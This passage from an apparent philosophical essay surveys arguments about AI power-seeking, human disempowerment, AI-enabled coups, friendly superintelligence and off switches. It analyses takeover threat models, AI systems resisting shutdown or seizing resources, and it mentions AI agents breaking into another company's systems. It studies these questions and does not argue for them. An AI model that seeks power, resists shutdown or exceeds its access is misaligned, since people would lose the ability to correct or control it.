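A robot will almost certainly take something that would help with every goal, as money nearly does, and will even run some risk to get it. But Tarsney points out that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others. A robot might have to choose between a large budget and working unobserved, and we cannot say which gives it more power until we know what it wants. Tarsney proves that no measure of power useful for most goals can rank every choice. The prediction that an agent will seek power works better if it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because it would then have to give up very little.

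Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Carlsmith's argument requires a stronger claim, that AI agents will want power enough to accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it. An AI that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea has the wrong goals, but it would not enslave people to make them drink it.

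Thorstad also doubts that capable systems would misunderstand their instructions badly enough to cause a disaster. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is fairly weak evidence, because a system that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. OpenAI's agents could presumably have explained what was wrong with breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Thorstad is more convincing about what the mathematics shows. The robot in the house has random goals and no scruples, while developers try, with mixed success, to give their systems particular goals and many scruples.

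### Three things people could lose

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) argues that people would not necessarily lose power if AI systems gained enormous power to do things. On this view, thinking that they must confuses power to with power over. When one agent gains illegitimate power over another, the other does lose something. But when a researcher finds a cure for cancer, she gains wealth and influence, and her patients gain years in which to do what they like.

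It takes further argument to show that AI's power would mean a loss for humanity. Bales distinguishes three such losses: domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement. Bales uses "domination" for any illegitimate power over someone, which is broader than Pettit's use. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, for instance by getting food and shelter and making friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization.

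| | What happens to people | When it becomes likely |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems use illegitimate power over them | AI can overpower people but still wants their labour or fears their resistance, and force works better than trade |
| Incapacitation | They can no longer build good lives | AI has such vast goals that it takes the resources people need, or controls most of what they do |
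| Disenfranchisement | They no longer shape civilization | AI has goals vast enough to give it a reason to run civilization or take most of its resources |

The table describes domination that AI systems actively exercise. Bales thinks AI as powerful as some people fear would plausibly have the capacity to control humanity. On Pettit's account, that capacity is enough for domination. It is harder to say whether AI would use it.

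An AI could use people only if it were strong enough to control them. But if it were much stronger than that, it could do their work better itself and they would pose no threat to it, so it would have little reason to control them. Bales calls the range between these two levels of capability the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists.

Even inside the zone, an AI might do better by trading than by attacking. People would fight back against an attack, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and the AI could get the same labour with less risk by paying wages. But Bales notes that countries sometimes use trade to get power over one another, and an AI could do the same to people. An AI that was the only employer in a remote town would be in much the same position as the cannery owner, and its workers could make much the same complaint.

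The forum post *Three Notions of "Power"* also expects a powerful AI to have little interest in ruling people, because ranking one another is an instinct that humans share with other animals. The post gives an example of each kind of power. The Chinese emperor Zhu Di had dominance, since envoys had to honour him, but he often gave them more than they brought. A founder of Instagram had bargaining power and got rich while employing almost nobody. The farmer Benjamin Jesty had the ability to get what he wanted, and in 1774 he protected his family from smallpox by deliberately giving them cowpox. The post predicts that an AI would want the last two kinds. A reader objected that law, taxes and defence all rest on dominance. That seems right, because the founder's money would have been worth little if nobody had enforced his contracts.

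An AI could incapacitate people without giving anyone orders, by taking the land and energy they need, as a company might ruin a fishing village by draining the lake. How much it would take depends on its goals. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute needs very little, but one that has to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, can always use more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, imagined a system whose goals required so many resources that it would use even the atoms in people's bodies.

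People could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably. In one of Bales's cases, humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. Everyone on Earth could live as well as they do now, and Bales is unsure whether this counts as disempowerment. One reason to think it does is that systems with a galaxy's resources could probably take the Earth too. Bales suggests that humanity might deter them with terrible weapons, but people who depended on such weapons would still have good reason to worry.

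Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems become vastly more capable than people, have enormous goals and pursue power without limit. The most radical losses of power require AI to become extremely powerful, and Bales finds the existing arguments for that outcome speculative.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Bales sets aside cases where no AI system tries to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence permanently without any AI planning it. People can steer an economy or a state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and states also serve people because they depend on people to function. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers healthy and educated, even if no minister cares about them.

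If machines could do nearly everything better and more cheaply, this reason would disappear. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to competitors that used AI. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and it could use AI to influence what they believed. The companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying for laws that made them even richer.

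Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. They report that wages have made up around 60% of the American economy for over a century. Suppose the economy grows to twenty times its present size while the share that goes to wages falls to 6%. If the economy is now worth 100 units, wages change as follows:

now: 0.60 × 100 = 60

later: 0.06 × 2,000 = 120

Suppose workers as a group earn twice as much as before, but the share of the economy they control falls to a tenth of what it was. This is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if competition from machines drives up the price of land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, which may happen even if their wages have doubled.

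In this scenario, perhaps no agent has power over humanity. Each firm and ministry responds to its competitors, as the town's employers all assumed that mothers would not work late. On Lazar's usage, people would have lost a great deal of "power to" without anyone gaining the corresponding "power over" them. Lazar's account of self-determination helps explain why they could still object, since they would no longer set the terms on which they lived together, but it would be hard to know whom to ask for a justification.

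People would presumably notice at some point, and they could vote for a share of AI's profits while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same companies would use their wealth to influence those votes. This is plausible for some countries, but not obviously for all. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters because if machines stopped improving while they still needed millions of people to supervise and repair them, those people could go on strike.

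Tom Davidson and colleagues described a faster route in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). AI would replace the people whose cooperation coups have so far needed, as in the warning in Anthropic's constitution. A president or the head of an AI company might deploy systems loyal to one person, secretly build the same loyalty into systems the army relies on, or keep the most capable systems for a small group.

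This route doesn't require an AI to want power. It works best if the AI does exactly what its owner says, so making AI obedient could make this danger worse. Existing moral theories can already explain what would be wrong with this outcome. A few people would have power over everyone else, and nobody would have authorized them or be able to remove them.

### Pets of a friendly master

All these routes end badly for people because AI systems, or the people who use them, do not care enough about everyone else. Many researchers therefore hope to build a friendly superintelligence, one that is far more intelligent than people and looks after their interests. Sparrow thinks it would still make them unfree. The argument starts from a remark that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky made in 1970, that if people were lucky, computers might "decide to keep us as pets". It runs roughly as follows:

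1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free if anything dominates them.
3. Whatever can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

The first claim is hard to deny if it means only that freedom is worth having. The second and third come from Pettit and are open to the doubts that Carter, Kramer and Kolodny raised about the example of the kindly master.

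On Kolodny's account of inferiority, only individuals can rank above one another, so the answer for a superintelligence is less clear. If a superintelligence is more like a company, nobody ranks below it. Even if it counts as an individual, it may not subordinate anyone as long as it keeps to itself, like the gentle giant on his hill.

Sparrow defends the fourth claim by considering a machine that always asks people what they want and then does it. This machine would resemble a government that listens to its citizens, but Sparrow says that citizens also need a way to make the government stop, and that the ultimate check on a government is their capacity to overthrow it. Most writers on superintelligence assume that it could outwit any human attempt to limit its power. If so, people could only ask it to stop and hope that it did.

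Sparrow concludes that if there is a real risk of creating such a machine, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. Perhaps in some circumstances they should agree to become its pets, but Sparrow regards that prospect as a threat.

Luck (2024) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that if even a friendly superintelligence would be bad, people can reject the project of building one without working out how likely it is to kill them. Luck compares the choice to boarding a plane. People fly although a few planes crash, because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everybody survived, they would refuse to board without needing to know the odds of a crash.

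### A good God

Luck replies that the same argument would count against God. Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's minimal conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow him. He might consult people before interfering, but the machine might do that too. So anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also hope there is no God. Many people, including some who do not believe in God, would find this hard to accept.

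A republican could accept it anyway, but the two cases also differ in a way that Luck does not discuss. Nobody gave God his power or could have withheld it. People would have to build the superintelligence, so those who would be under its power can ask the builders why anything should have that much power over them, as Paula can ask legislators why her landlord may evict her at will. Luck also imagines an immensely powerful and kind alien civilization, and says that wishing it did not exist would be suspect. The same difference applies, since no company is deciding whether to create the aliens.

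The comparison with God succeeds against part of Sparrow's argument. Someone who would be glad to discover that a good God existed does not think the mere existence of a benevolent power that nobody can resist is bad overall. They could still object to people creating such a power without asking everyone else.

Luck then argues that losing some freedom might not be bad. In the first of two imagined futures, people have a friendly superintelligence that cannot act against their interests. Their new technologies slowly corrupt them until they live only for luxury, and they destroy or subdue every other civilization in the galaxy to protect that luxury. In the second future, technology corrupts people in the same way, but the superintelligence can act against their interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the superintelligence dominates humanity in it.

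Luck's more ordinary example is parents. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily with their children would also deprive the children of intimacy and good care. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something is still able to stop them when it is right to do so.

Luck's story about the galaxy shows at most that domination can be better than a massacre. The aliens' lives outweigh people's objection to the machine, but the objection remains. People in the second future could complain that the machine also had the power to stop them from doing decent things. It would have been better for the attack to be stopped by a court in which the aliens could sue and which people helped to control, but the story includes no such court.

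Luck recognizes that the example of parents does not help much with adults. Parents' power should shrink as their children grow up, while a superintelligence's lead over people might keep growing. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate anyone, and claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad.

### A machine that could not want to harm anyone

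Sparrow's argument might not apply to a machine designed to be unable to want to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes this from a machine that could want to harm people but never will. The second machine is like Paula's landlord, who could evict her but never would. Sparrow thinks it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. For people to be free, the machine's design would have to make it impossible for it to want to harm them.

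Sparrow doubts that anyone could build this machine, and wonders whether something with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt, which is that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less capable of acting. Swinburne's God cannot want to do anything immoral or irrational either.

Whether the escape works depends on which of Pettit's definitions one uses. It works on the 1997 version, which Sparrow quotes, if the design forces the machine to track people's interests as they see them. Luck mostly relies on the later version, which requires control. On that version the machine resembles Leo's trustee, because people would be safe from it but would not control it.

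The later version seems to identify a real problem, which is that the machine's designers have to decide what counts as harm. Suppose they count any serious risk of death, and the machine closes every mountain to climbers. It cannot want to hurt the climbers and believes it is helping them. Climbers who disagree have nobody to appeal to, and the designers may have died a century ago. Sparrow also worries that a fixed idea of people's interests could stop matching what they want. Letting people revise the idea would help, but their safety would then depend on their control over the machine as well as on its inability to want certain things.

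### The off switch

Sparrow's fourth claim depends on people being unable to stop the machine. Some developers say they intend to keep the ability to stop their models. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is evidence of what Microsoft wants, not of how its models behave.

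The pattern that Turner and colleagues found holds for most goals but not all, so a model could accept shutdown, and Microsoft can try to train one that does. If Microsoft succeeded, people could end the model's power over them whenever they chose.

But it matters why the off switch works. Suppose the kindly master promises to free her slave whenever he asks, and she always keeps her word. He is much better off, but he still depends on her keeping the promise. A superintelligence that could resist shutdown but has learned not to is in the master's position. Sparrow could therefore say that this learning makes the machine friendlier but no less dominant. The answer changes if engineers can cut off the electricity whatever the machine wants, because then the check does not depend on its will. Present models are probably closer to this second case, but Sparrow's argument is about machines that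 engineers could not control in this way.

A switch is also of little use if people cannot afford to press it. In Morriss's terms, they may have the ability to stop a system and lack the ableness. Suppose the switch itself works 99% of the time, but people notice a serious problem soon enough only half the time, and when they do, half the time they can't stop the system because the hospitals would stop too. If these chances are independent, the chance that they can stop it when it goes wrong is:

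0.99 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

A better switch could raise this figure by less than one percentage point, while keeping hospitals able to run without the system could nearly double it. This connects to the worry that Kulveit and colleagues raise, because turning AI off becomes more disruptive as institutions come to rely on it.

Even if people could switch the machine off without unacceptable harm, they would have only crude control over it. Citizens who could abolish their government but never appeal against a decision would have to put up with many bad decisions. The climbers could not reasonably ask everyone else to give up the machine that runs the hospitals just to get their mountains back. They would need a way to contest the closure, and someone with the authority to overrule the machine without shutting it down.

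Finally, somebody has to be able to shut an AI system down. If only Microsoft can shut down its models, then Microsoft has the final say rather than the models. The head of a company whose AI systems always obeyed would be well placed to carry out the sort of coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. Giving a court, a regulator and the company each the power to stop a system would make such a coup harder, but any one of them could then stop a system that the others had good reason to keep running.
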